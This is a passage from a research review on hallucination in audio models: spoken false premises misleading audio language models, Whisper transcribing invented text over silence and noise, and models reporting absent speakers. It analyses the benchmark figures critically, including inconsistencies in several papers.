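However, the models don't accept every false premise. On spoken arithmetic problems, a false premise overturned only 2.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers and 3.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni's, perhaps because these models could reliably work out the answer themselves. It overturned 36.1% of Audio Flamingo 3's. A false premise may mislead a model most when the model's own evidence is weak, in which case compliance and poor hearing would both contribute to the errors.

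### A voice that names the absent sound

The second version of AHA-Eval puts the false claim in the recording itself. It also changes the "direct" question from a yes/no question to a request to describe everything in the clip.

| Model | Random, describe | Random, presupposing | Plausible, describe | Plausible, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.5% | 98.7% | 58.2% | 99.2% |
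| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.2% | 67.0% | 38.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.7% | 91.7% | 47.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.9% | 59.6% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 74.4% | 64.7% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| R1-AQA | 10.5% | 96.5% | 10.5% | 93.2% |

All these figures come from the paper's table, which conflicts with its abstract and text. The abstract gives Audio Flamingo 3 a success rate of 95.35%, which isn't in the table. On the description task, the text gives the same model rates of 53.40% for random sounds and 67.05% for plausible ones, while the table gives 58.50% and 58.24%. Plausible sounds are therefore clearly more effective than random ones according to the text, but not according to the table.

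Seth and colleagues conclude that a spoken cue is much more effective than a typed question, citing rises such as Audio Flamingo 3's from 1.9% on direct questions. But that comparison changes the question as well as the recording. Comparing the presupposing columns is fairer because the form of the question stays the same. In those columns, the spoken cue raised every model's rate for plausible sounds by 5 to 18 percentage points. For random sounds, it raised the rate for four models and lowered it for two, including a fall of about 20 points for GPT-4 Audio. The spoken cue seems to add to the problem, but by much less than the direct columns suggest.

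The description task has another difficulty because the voice is part of the recording. A complete description should mention that a woman says she can hear a dog. That isn't a hallucinated sound, because it reports her claim without endorsing it. The judge should accept such an answer, since it is instructed to check whether the answer treats the sound as real. Shorter descriptions, such as "a woman talking about a barking dog, then singing", are harder to classify.

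We don't know how often the judge gets these cases wrong. The 200 answers that people checked came from the whole benchmark, which has eight combinations of sound, question and voice. If the answers were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 25, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on this combination.

The examples on the project page show that at least some models reported absent sounds as real, rather than just repeating what the voice said. Gemini 3 Pro correctly quoted a woman saying that she could hear a dog, then added that a dog barked throughout the clip. Audio Flamingo 3 described a cat's meowing as "high-pitched and repetitive" in a recording of a jackhammer.

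Other examples look more like confusion between a word and a sound. In five of the 13, the question is when an absent sound occurs, and in all five the model places it within the first three seconds, around the time that the voice mentions it. For instance, Audio Flamingo 3 put a toilet flush at 1.7 to 2.7 seconds, which may be the position of the words "toilet flushing". The answer is still false, but the error is closer to AHa-Bench's confusion between speech and sound than to invention.

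Six of the 13 examples are also mislabeled, with description requests marked as presupposing a sound or the reverse. The main table probably doesn't have this problem, because R1-AQA scored 10.5% on one kind of question and 96.5% on the other, and such a large gap would be unlikely if the two kinds were badly mixed up.

### Spoken claims with a plain yes/no question

*One Waveform, Two Stories* (Wang, Li and Yoshino, 2026) avoids the problem with descriptions by asking whether "the sound of" something is present, both with and without a voice. A model that understands the question can't answer yes just because someone mentions the sound. The recordings also come from a collection whose test portion is exhaustively labeled, so a supposedly absent sound is much less likely to be present.

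Without speech, Qwen3-Omni's balanced accuracy was 91.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on present and absent sounds, so the model's false-positive rate was at most about 17%. When a voice falsely claimed a sound was present, the model answered yes 95.0% of the time. This is strong evidence that spoken claims can cause false reports in a model that usually judges the same kind of sound correctly.

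The effect was much weaker when a voice denied a sound that was in the recording. In that case, the recording itself contains evidence against the claim. Qwen3-Omni followed these false denials only 22.9% of the time. Another model, Spatial-Omni, followed them 1.2% of the time, compared with 95.4% for false claims that an absent sound was present.

The voice in this test overlaps with the sound and could partly hide it. More answers followed the voice when it was louder. But hiding can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed on a separate task in which the voice spoke after the other sounds had finished. Qwen3-Omni identified the order of two sounds correctly 98.2% of the time without speech, and 58.4% of the time when a voice then gave the wrong order.

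Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that speakers might be wrong. On presence questions, 67.5% of MOSS-Audio's answers followed a false claim without the warning, and 24.1% did with it. Its balanced accuracy barely changed (65.7% to 64.9%) because it also began to deny sounds that were present. The warning seems to have made the model more inclined to answer no without improving its ability to tell present sounds from absent ones.

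The same warning helped Qwen3-Omni more. When it had to pick the sound in a clip from five options while a voice made a false claim, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 59.3%. Without the warning, it had evidently relied on the voice despite having useful information about the sound.

A false claim may mislead models more when it is spoken in the audio than when it is typed in the prompt. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, asked models what kind of place the background noise in a clip suggested. In one condition, the speech in the clip pointed to a different place. In another, the speech matched the noise but a typed prompt was misleading. Six of the seven models did worse with misleading speech than with a misleading prompt. Qwen3-Omni, for example, was right 14.3% of the time in the first condition and 29.8% in the second. However, the speech in the second condition pointed to the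 right answer, which gave models a helpful cue they lacked in the first.

### Questions with no valid answer

A list of options can also take something false for granted. If a clip contains a barking dog and the options are cat, bird, lion and frog, the question assumes that one of them is right. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, turned ordinary multiple-choice questions into three kinds that have no valid answer:

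- In absent answer detection, they remove the correct option, as in the dog example, and add "None of the above".
- In incompatible answer set detection, the options are of the wrong kind. For example, a model hears a violin and has to choose an instrument from a list of emotions or "None of the above".
- In incompatible audio question detection, the recording can't settle the question, as when someone asks what colour a barking dog is.

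Only the first of these comes close to measuring hallucinated sounds. A model that guesses the dog's colour makes an unsupported claim about a dog that is in the recording.

Kuan and Lee first give each model the original question and count the altered version only if the model got the original right:

$$\text{conditional accuracy} = \frac{\text{originals answered correctly and altered versions rejected}}{\text{originals answered correctly}}$$

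This removes many cases in which the model couldn't identify the sound. The table shows results for animal sounds. The first column is ordinary accuracy and the others are conditional. BALSa-MA is Kuan and Lee's own model.

| Model | Original question | Correct option removed | Wrong kind of options | Audio can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
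| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Qwen2.5-Omni chose "None of the above" for 83.6% of the questions with the wrong kind of options, so it was able to select that answer. When the options were other animals, it did so only 20.5% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among five options. As in AHA-Eval, plausible alternatives were much harder to reject than absurd ones.

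Mishearing could still play some part. A model that only roughly recognises a bark might choose "dog" when that is an option and "cat" when it isn't, so a correct first answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the bark accurately.

Audio Flamingo 3's results need a different explanation. It almost never chose "None of the above", even when none of the other options was an animal, so its 0.7% is weak evidence about how well it recognizes sounds. It did better on altered questions from MMAU, a broader benchmark, scoring 48.5% when the correct option was removed. For MMAU questions that couldn't be answered from the audio, the paper's text gives its score as 99.1%, but the table lists 9.8% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 99.1% for the older Audio Flamingo 2.

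These results come from multiple-choice tests, but users who ask open questions don't supply a "None of the above" option. *Pardon?* (2026) examines spoken questions that lack a usable answer and finds that most audio models fail to recognise the problem and ask for clarification.

Kuan and Lee also told three models to reason about whether each question was answerable before choosing. With the correct animal removed, conditional accuracy rose from 20.5% to 59.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.7% to 31.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. The content of the instruction may matter, because a general request to think step by step made Qwen2.5-Omni accept more false premises in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*.

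## Speech recognisers that write sentences over silence and noise

A request for a transcript also implies that somebody is speaking. If nobody is, the correct transcript is empty, and any words the recogniser writes are invented. Recordings in which nobody speaks, called non-speech audio, are therefore the cleanest test of fabrication. Testers only need to be sure that the clip contains no speech. They don't need a list of every sound in it, a judge to read the answer, or a way to tell misheard words from invented ones.

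Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser whose encoder several audio language models reuse. The decoder that writes its transcripts is itself a language model, with a learned prior over text. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the transcripts by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of this training data paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text, which taught the model to produce text for all three.

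Whisper has a built-in filter for text invented over silence or noise. The decoder estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech. By default, Whisper discards its text for that stretch if the probability is above 60% and its confidence in the words is low. Invented text often gets through because the decoder assigns it high confidence.

### Scoring an empty transcript

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

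$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

Here $S$, $I$ and $D$ are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, inserted and deleted, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. For non-speech audio $N$ is zero, so the rate is undefined. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, instead count the share of non-speech clips for which any text remains after filtering. Other studies define similar hallucination rates, but they use different filters and differ on whether a lone full stop counts as a hallucination.

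Word error rate is a poor measure of invented text even when the recording contains speech. In one recording, a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got two of the six words wrong and added a nine-word sentence about a mixing bowl, for a word error rate of 11/6, or 183%. In an otherwise perfect transcript of 300 words, the same added sentence would have given a rate of 3%, the same as nine misheard words. In *HALAS*, a set of transcripts in which people marked the invented text, transcripts containing inventions had word error rates as low as 6.25% (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026).

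### Whisper on 300,000 recordings without speech

The largest test is by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They collected 301,317 clips, 84% of them from AudioSet, and used the labels to remove anything with speech, other human voices or music. They also added artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 121,378 (40.3%) of the clips.

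Some of these clips may contain unlabelled speech, because AudioSet labels are incomplete, but the outputs are too repetitive for this to explain most of the result. "Thank you" accounts for 24.8% of them and "thanks for watching" for 10.3%. The ten most common outputs make up half the total. Further down the list are "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and "subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling project. Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, and audio language models produce similar ones.

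A few outputs are arguably not hallucinations. Whisper sometimes wrote "meow", or "woof" for a dog, which are reasonable transcriptions of sounds in the clips. These cases are too rare to matter much. "Meow" makes up about 0.5% of outputs, and in a separate test on 8,272 AudioSet clips, the hallucination rate for animal sounds was 40.2%, close to the rate for sounds made by objects.

The length of a clip also affects the result, though it's unclear how. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the files to make clips of fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips. The 8,272 AudioSet clips were also ten seconds long, and Whisper wrote text for about 41% of those, so the 11.6% figure is probably partly due to how the researchers chose or edited the files.

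The test shows that the sound alone doesn't determine the text Whisper invents. After the researchers changed a file's length, fewer than a third of the invented texts matched what Whisper had written for the original file.

### Differences between models

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, September 2026) tested five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. Three are OpenAI's, and the other two are Malay versions that the company Mesolitica trained partly on non-speech clips to discourage them from inventing words. The first three rows of the table show how often each model wrote words when nobody was speaking, and the last two show how well it transcribed real or synthetic speech.

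| Test | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3 turbo | Malay large-v2 | Malay turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words over room tone (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Words over music (600) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 69.7% | 31.0% |
| Words over other sounds (1,168) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 76.0% | 9.3% |
| Spoken stock phrases recovered (6,267) | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
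| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Room tone is the faint background noise of a quiet room. There are only 42 room-tone clips, so each one shifts the result by 2.4 percentage points, and small differences in the first row mean little. Some of the music may contain singing, so the third row is the most reliable of the three. All three OpenAI models wrote something for every clip if a lone full stop counts as output.

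The fourth row shows whether a model can still transcribe phrases like "thank you for watching" when somebody actually says them. Zolkepli argues that the Malay turbo model became less likely to write text in general, not better at recognising silence. In signal detection theory, this means its threshold for writing text rose but its sensitivity didn't improve.

The phrase test is weak evidence for this, because 92% of the synthetic phrases are in languages other than English and the Malay models had lost much of their ability in other languages. They may have failed to recognise the words, whatever their threshold. A better sign is that the Malay turbo model wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated several times.

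The rates for large-v3 also depend on how researchers apply the filter. On non-speech clips from the FSD50K collection, Zolkepli reports 89.9%, Aparin and colleagues 73.6%, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala 21.35%. Zolkepli probably counted text before any filtering. Aparin and colleagues followed Whisper's default rule, which keeps text when the decoder is confident in it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe discarding text whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 60%. Their 21.35% may also be a copying error, since their table gives the same rate for Whisper small. Comparisons between methods are therefore much safer within one study than across studies.

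### Removing invented text without removing speech

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared several remedies for Whisper large-v3. Their method, projection, looks for directions in the decoder's internal vectors that separate non-speech clips with invented text from those that Whisper correctly left blank. It then removes those directions as the model runs. One version does this for every clip, and the other only for clips that Whisper already classifies as probably containing no speech. A voice activity detector is a separate program that finds the parts of a recording with speech and passes only those to the recogniser.

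| Method | Text on non-speech clips | Word error rate, easier / harder audiobooks | Speech clips wrongly discarded, easier / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with its usual filter | 47.2% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Filter threshold lowered to 50% | 46.0% | 4.2% / 5.9% | 0.08% / 0% |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Projection when speech seems unlikely | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
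| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |

The first column averages three collections of everyday sounds. Across the three sizes of Whisper tested, always-on projection cut the rate from 31.3% to 2.4%, and selective projection cut it to 3.7%.

The voice activity detector looks like the best choice for most purposes. It left slightly more invented text than selective projection, but it discarded no real speech and made transcription more accurate. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note that their method needs no external program, and suggest sending doubtful clips to a person instead of deleting them. Audiobooks are clean recordings of fluent readers, so any of these methods could discard more real speech when the speaker is quiet or hesitant.

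Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's vectors instead of the decoder's. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, and adjusted the features that best predicted invented text. This reduced the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% for Whisper small. But large-v3 also became worse at transcribing speech, especially in Chinese. Its word error rate on the easier English audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and its character error rate on a set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. Changing one layer of the encoder instead of two reduced the rate of invented text almost as much, to 29.0%, and raised the English word error rate to only 2.4%, but the Chinese transcripts were still badly damaged.

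Another remedy is to delete known stock phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech clips with non-speech audio added before or after. Deleting these phrases and repeated text reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. A voice activity detector reduced it to 8.0%, and using both reduced it to 6.5%. They also report detecting no hallucinations after the deletion, but their check looked only for the repetitions and phrases they had just deleted, so it could not have found any.

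A phrase list also can't safely include "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often say it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a smaller list from their own clips and found that it lowered the hallucination rate on non-speech audio by only about three percentage points.

Zolkepli tried to train the model to make this distinction. He fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in each pair used ordinary speech and non-speech clips with empty transcripts, and one also used 22,845 synthetic recordings of the stock phrases. Adding the spoken phrases reduced the number of words the model wrote over voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and helped it recover real phrases in 32.

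The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 before training, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. Its English word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The first two changes look like a real improvement in sensitivity, but the phrase test used synthetic voices from the same generators as the training data, so some of the gain may not carry over to human speakers. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, the model still wrote words for 47.8%.

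### Inventions in transcripts of real speakers

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented passages in ordinary use. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 13,140 clips were each about a sentence long and averaged ten seconds.

The researchers ran every clip through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented words are more likely than real ones to change between runs, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked those clips by hand. Whisper had invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were identical in both runs.

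Koenecke and colleagues judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text contained something harmful. They found violent or sexual content or stereotypes in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers, in 8%. In one case, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

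Inventions appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the others. Speakers with aphasia also paused more, with no voice in 41% of a clip on average, compared with 15% for the other group. In a regression, inventions were more likely in clips with a higher share of silence, but also in clips with longer utterances, and the speakers without aphasia said about four more words per clip. The aphasia group's extra silence raised the estimated odds of an invention by about 28%, while the other group's extra words raised them by about 25%. Pauses therefore seem to matter, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between the groups.

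When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in 12 of them. Speech recognition services from five other companies invented nothing comparable in any of the clips. The researchers had chosen the clips because Whisper had failed on them, so this result doesn't show that the other services never invent text. A modified version of Whisper, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

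A follow-up from the same group, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), gives a fairer comparison. They tested six commercial services on 6,185 longer AphasiaBank clips and confirmed invented text in 56 of Whisper's transcripts (at least 0.9%), 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. They found none in the other five services' transcripts, even though Microsoft's had the worst word error rate of the six. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the transcripts date from October 2023, so the results don't describe the current services.

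Recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. For HALAS, annotators marked text with no phonetic connection to the speech in transcripts of company earnings calls. All seven recognisers, including three from NVIDIA, invented text in between 21.4% and 43.8% of the 3,611 clips. Users would see far lower rates, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. The clips came from a pool of 57,390, and annotators confirmed that Whisper large-v3 invented text in 858. Its rate across the whole pool would be 1.5% even if it invented nothing in the rest. This count includes single words such as "you", so it is broader than Koenecke and colleagues' count.

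These clips all contain speech, so a voice activity detector can't discard them. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Whisper's confidence, its no-speech probability and a measure of repetition, but it reached an F1 of only 23.6% at detecting the hallucinations in HALAS.

Invented text is most dangerous in medical transcripts. For the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who described Whisper making up text. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, according to the version of the report in Fortune (2024), although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Developers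 said the inventions tended to occur during pauses, background sounds or music. The reports show that doctors were using the technology, but not how often Nabla's tool invented text. Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, so its tool's rate could be higher or lower than the standard model's.

### Why 40% and 1% can both be right

Whisper wrote text for 40% of the clips without speech and added an invented passage to 1% of the spoken sentences. This gap is probably due mainly to the difference in audio, though the two studies also used different versions of Whisper and different definitions.

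Another experiment by Barański and colleagues supports this. They took 80 speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech audio before the speech, after it, or both. They detected invented or repeated text in 0.3% of the results with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so a long enough addition can create a window with no speech.

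Zolkepli found a similar contrast between AudioSet and GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and online videos cut into clips of speech. He ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each and counted those whose transcripts had long repetitions or contained words where a voice activity detector found no speech. The rate was 54.7% for AudioSet and 0.41% for GigaSpeech. Part of this gap comes from the method, which can't detect an invented sentence in a clip that also contains speech unless the sentence repeats. The result still shows why researchers who test only on carefully cut speech may never notice the problem.

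For someone using a recogniser, the overall rate depends on how much of the recording has no speech. Suppose that Whisper invents text for 40% of clips without speech and 1% of clips with it. If 5% of the clips contain no speech, the overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 1\% \approx 3\%$$

About two-thirds of these inventions would come from the few silent clips, which a voice activity detector could remove.

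The rate also depends on how long a recording each transcript covers. A University of Michigan researcher found made-up text in 80% of the transcriptions he inspected, according to *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*, Tom's Hardware's account of the Associated Press investigation. This is compatible with a 1% rate per short clip if the recordings were long. If each ten-second clip has an independent 1% chance of containing made-up text, a recording of about 27 minutes has an 80% chance of containing some.

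## Speech and speakers that audio language models invent

Unlike a speech recogniser, an audio language model can answer that nobody is speaking. But the question "What does the speaker say?" implies that someone is, so a model that makes up a sentence in reply might be accepting that premise, filling in likely text as Whisper does, or both.

### Questions about a speaker who isn't there

HalluAudio has two sets of such questions. In the first, 192 questions ask what the speaker says in a clip that contains only noise. In the second, 172 questions ask what a woman says in a recording without a woman's voice, or what a man says in one without a man's. Zhao and colleagues report these accuracies:

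| Model | Noise only | Absent woman or man |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Omni2 | 99.93% | 12.94% |
| Kimi-Audio | 8.40% | 82.57% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.04% | 3.51% |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.62% | 0.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14% | 7.56% |
| Qwen-Audio | 1.86% | 0.13% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 1.56% | 3.49% |
| Llama-Omni | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.00% | 18.97% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| Pengi | 0.00% | 0.00% |

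Ten of the 11 models scored below 9% on noise. A model can also fail by refusing or giving an odd reply, so the failure rate of over 91% may overstate how often these models invented speech.

Six models invented speech in the paper's printed example of a noise clip, and two of them gave phrases typical of online videos. MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" Qwen2-Audio may have memorised its answer, "Kids are talking by the door", which is one of the two sentences that actors read in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech. The other three answers fit no obvious pattern. GPT-4o-Audio, for example, reported a passage about rising tuition costs.

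### The model that scored 99.93%

Llama-Omni2's score suggests near-perfect recognition of noise, but on the example clip that Zhao and colleagues print, the model claimed to have no access to the recording, which they list as an error. They mark only Step-Audio-2's answer as correct.

Zhao and colleagues' automatic scoring may follow a different rule. It labels replies "Refusal" if they say something like "I cannot determine" or claim to have no access to the audio. They don't specify whether a refusal is correct when the clip is only noise. Their commentary on the printed clip describes abstaining as appropriate, which contradicts how they marked it.

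The scores suggest that the automatic scoring counted Llama-Omni2's refusals as correct. Otherwise, the printed clip would have to be both one of Llama-Omni2's failures, which were fewer than one answer in a thousand, and one of Step-Audio-2's successes, which were 1.56% of its answers, or three clips out of 192. By chance, the two would coincide on about one clip in 90,000. Zhao and colleagues may have chosen an unusual clip, but it seems more likely that the table and the printed example were judged by different rules. Llama-Omni2 may claim to have no access whatever the clip contains, in which case its score is no evidence that it can recognise noise.

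The 99.93% score is also inconsistent with the number of answers the paper describes. Zhao and colleagues ran each model three times on 192 questions, which gives 576 answers, so a single error would give 99.83%. A score of 99.93% requires more than 1,300 answers. Llama-Omni's 0.11% is also impossible with 576 answers, since one correct answer would give 0.17%. Some models may have answered more questions than the paper describes.

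The evidence of frequent invention is clearest for Phi-4-Multimodal and MiMo-Audio. Both almost never refused to answer speech questions, scored close to zero on noise, and produced a stock phrase on the printed clip. Step-Audio-2 also rarely refused, but its low score could be partly due to a scoring method that rejects valid descriptions of noise, such as "static".

### Absent women and men

Low scores on the second set of questions are even weaker evidence of invention. The paper prints six models' wrong answers to a question about what the woman says in a recording without a woman's voice, and none of them describes a woman speaking. Two models asked for more context, two said the audio was missing, and Qwen2-Audio said it couldn't answer. GPT-4o-Audio said it couldn't help with identifying specific speakers, which looks like a privacy safeguard.

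A model that doesn't refuse can still fail by attributing the man's words to a woman, who would be a hallucinated speaker even though the words are real. The model might have mistaken the man's voice for a woman's, or ignored the word "female" and transcribed whatever it heard. Asking separately whether the speaker is a man or a woman would help distinguish these errors.

Kimi-Audio's 82.57% is by far the best score. The model doesn't seem to reach it by rejecting questions in general, since it scored only 8.40% on noise. But it might still deny that a woman is speaking when one is. To check, we would need its answers to the same question about recordings with a woman's voice.

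A newer test has this kind of control, although it concerns missing information rather than missing speakers. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about spoken passages, and a model must either answer or abstain. A model that always abstains would fail every answerable question. Some of the unanswerable questions presuppose something that the recording never establishes. One part of the test uses the same 214 questions (88 answerable and 126 unanswerable) with human and synthetic readings of the same passages to check whether the type of voice matters.

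### Silent clips

*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints 17 models' descriptions of the speech in two silent clips. The benchmark includes a category of silent recordings, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for it. The two clips can illustrate the problem, but they can't show how often models invent speech.

Twelve models reported speech in at least one of the clips. Audio Flamingo 3 reported "Thank you" in both, spoken by a man beside a waterfall in the first and by a woman in the second. MiMo-Audio also reported "Thank you" in the first clip, and both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni reported the single word "you" in the second. Kimi-Audio and Pengi reported no speech but did report other nonexistent sounds, including a drum kit and a guitar.

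Only Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in both clips without adding anything else. The newer Gemini models did worse. Gemini 3 Flash described a man speaking in the first clip and a man counting in Spanish before a guitar in the second. Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech in the first clip but reported a "dramatic monologue" in the second. Two clips are too few to show that newer models invent more speech overall, but they do show that some newer models still invent it.

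Most models received a prompt for a caption "describing the speech content", which may have encouraged these answers. The clips also may not be perfectly silent, because Niu and colleagues sorted recordings into categories with an automatic classifier, and Qwen3-Omni described the second clip as a low electronic tone. The recording may contain a real hum, but reporting a monologue would still be wrong.

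Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues (2025) tested longer silences in *BLAB*. They asked models how many people speak in a recording, then replaced the recording with silence or random noise, so the right answer was zero. Gemini received an hour of silence or noise, and Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo received five minutes. The models did worse on silence than on noise. We would expect the opposite if models invented speakers because they mistook noise for voices.

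Nobody seems to have published a large test of how the audio language models released in late 2026 respond to silence. Soi and colleagues measured a low hallucination rate on speech for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only on clips in which somebody speaks.

### Counting speakers

A model that counts six speakers in a conversation between five people may have counted one person twice rather than invented a voice. BLAB's main counting test contains 200 recordings, averaging 53 minutes, with between four and 80 speakers. For 60% of the recordings, Ahia and colleagues accept any count within a small range because the human annotators couldn't settle on one number.

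Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave an acceptable speaker count for only 8.0% and 8.5% of the recordings. They usually counted too few. Ahia and colleagues suggest that when the models counted too many, they probably mistook a returning speaker for a new one. On clips of up to 30 seconds, accuracy rose to 17.5% for Flash and 31.0% for Pro, so keeping track of voices over a long recording is only part of the difficulty. *UNICBench* (2026) also finds that, in audio, models make their largest counting errors on conversation, even though the correct counts are mostly single digits.

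Specialised systems make similar mistakes. The system in *Speaker Tracking* (2026) counted speakers correctly in every recording with one speaker and in 97.06% of those with two. With seven speakers, it was right 62.69% of the time and found eight 28.36% of the time, mainly because it split one voice into several. By contrast, *Beyond DER* (2026) describes a system that has almost no bias towards overcounting or undercounting with one to four speakers, but misses people in more crowded recordings. It drops some quiet speakers and merges others with somebody else.

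We can learn little about invented speakers from a speaker count. A model gets the right total if it misses a quiet guest and counts the host twice, or if it misses a real guest and invents another. To tell these cases apart, we would need to match each reported speaker with a voice in the recording.

### Extra words in conversations

Transcripts that label each speaker are one way to do this. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, to write down who said what, and when, in 297 recordings in six languages. The recordings last up to 30 minutes and have up to 20 speakers.

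One of their measures, the diarisation error rate, adds up three kinds of mistake about who is speaking when:

$$\text{diarisation error rate} = \frac{\text{missed speech} + \text{false speech} + \text{wrong speaker}}{\text{total speaking time}}$$

False speech is time when the transcript shows someone speaking but nobody is. This comes close to measuring invented turns, but the results for each language include it only as part of a combined rate. Outside Thai, that combined rate was 59% to 74% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9% to 19% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Gemini did much better on a measure that ignores timing, so its high rate probably comes mostly from wrong timestamps, which can count as false speech even when the words are real.

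The cpWER measure is a word error rate that also penalises attributing words to the wrong speaker. It first matches the speakers in the transcript to the real ones in the way that produces the fewest errors. A correctly transcribed word attributed to the wrong speaker can then count as two errors, a missing word for the person who said it and an extra word for someone else.

This puts a limit on how much wrong labels can explain. Every error involves a spoken word, a written word, or one of each, and no word can be part of more than one error. The number of errors therefore can't exceed the number of words spoken plus the number written, which gives

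$$\frac{\text{words written}}{\text{words spoken}} \geq \text{cpWER} - 1$$

Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cpWER of 245.7% on Thai. A model that wrote every word correctly but assigned them all to the wrong speakers would score at most 200%, so Gemini must have written at least 46 surplus words for every 100 spoken. Ge and colleagues attribute all the models' poor Thai results to speakers with similar voices, but confusing voices can't produce surplus words. Some of the surplus might come from the scoring, since Thai has no spaces between words and the software must decide where to split the text. Repetition could also account for some of it.

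By the same calculation, most of the high error rates are weak evidence of invention. Gemini 3.7 Flash's cpWER rose from 38.7% with two speakers to 111.3% with seven or more, but wrong labels and ordinary errors could explain all of that. The scores also leave out transcripts that the software couldn't read, including some in which a model got stuck repeating itself, so they may miss some of the worst failures.

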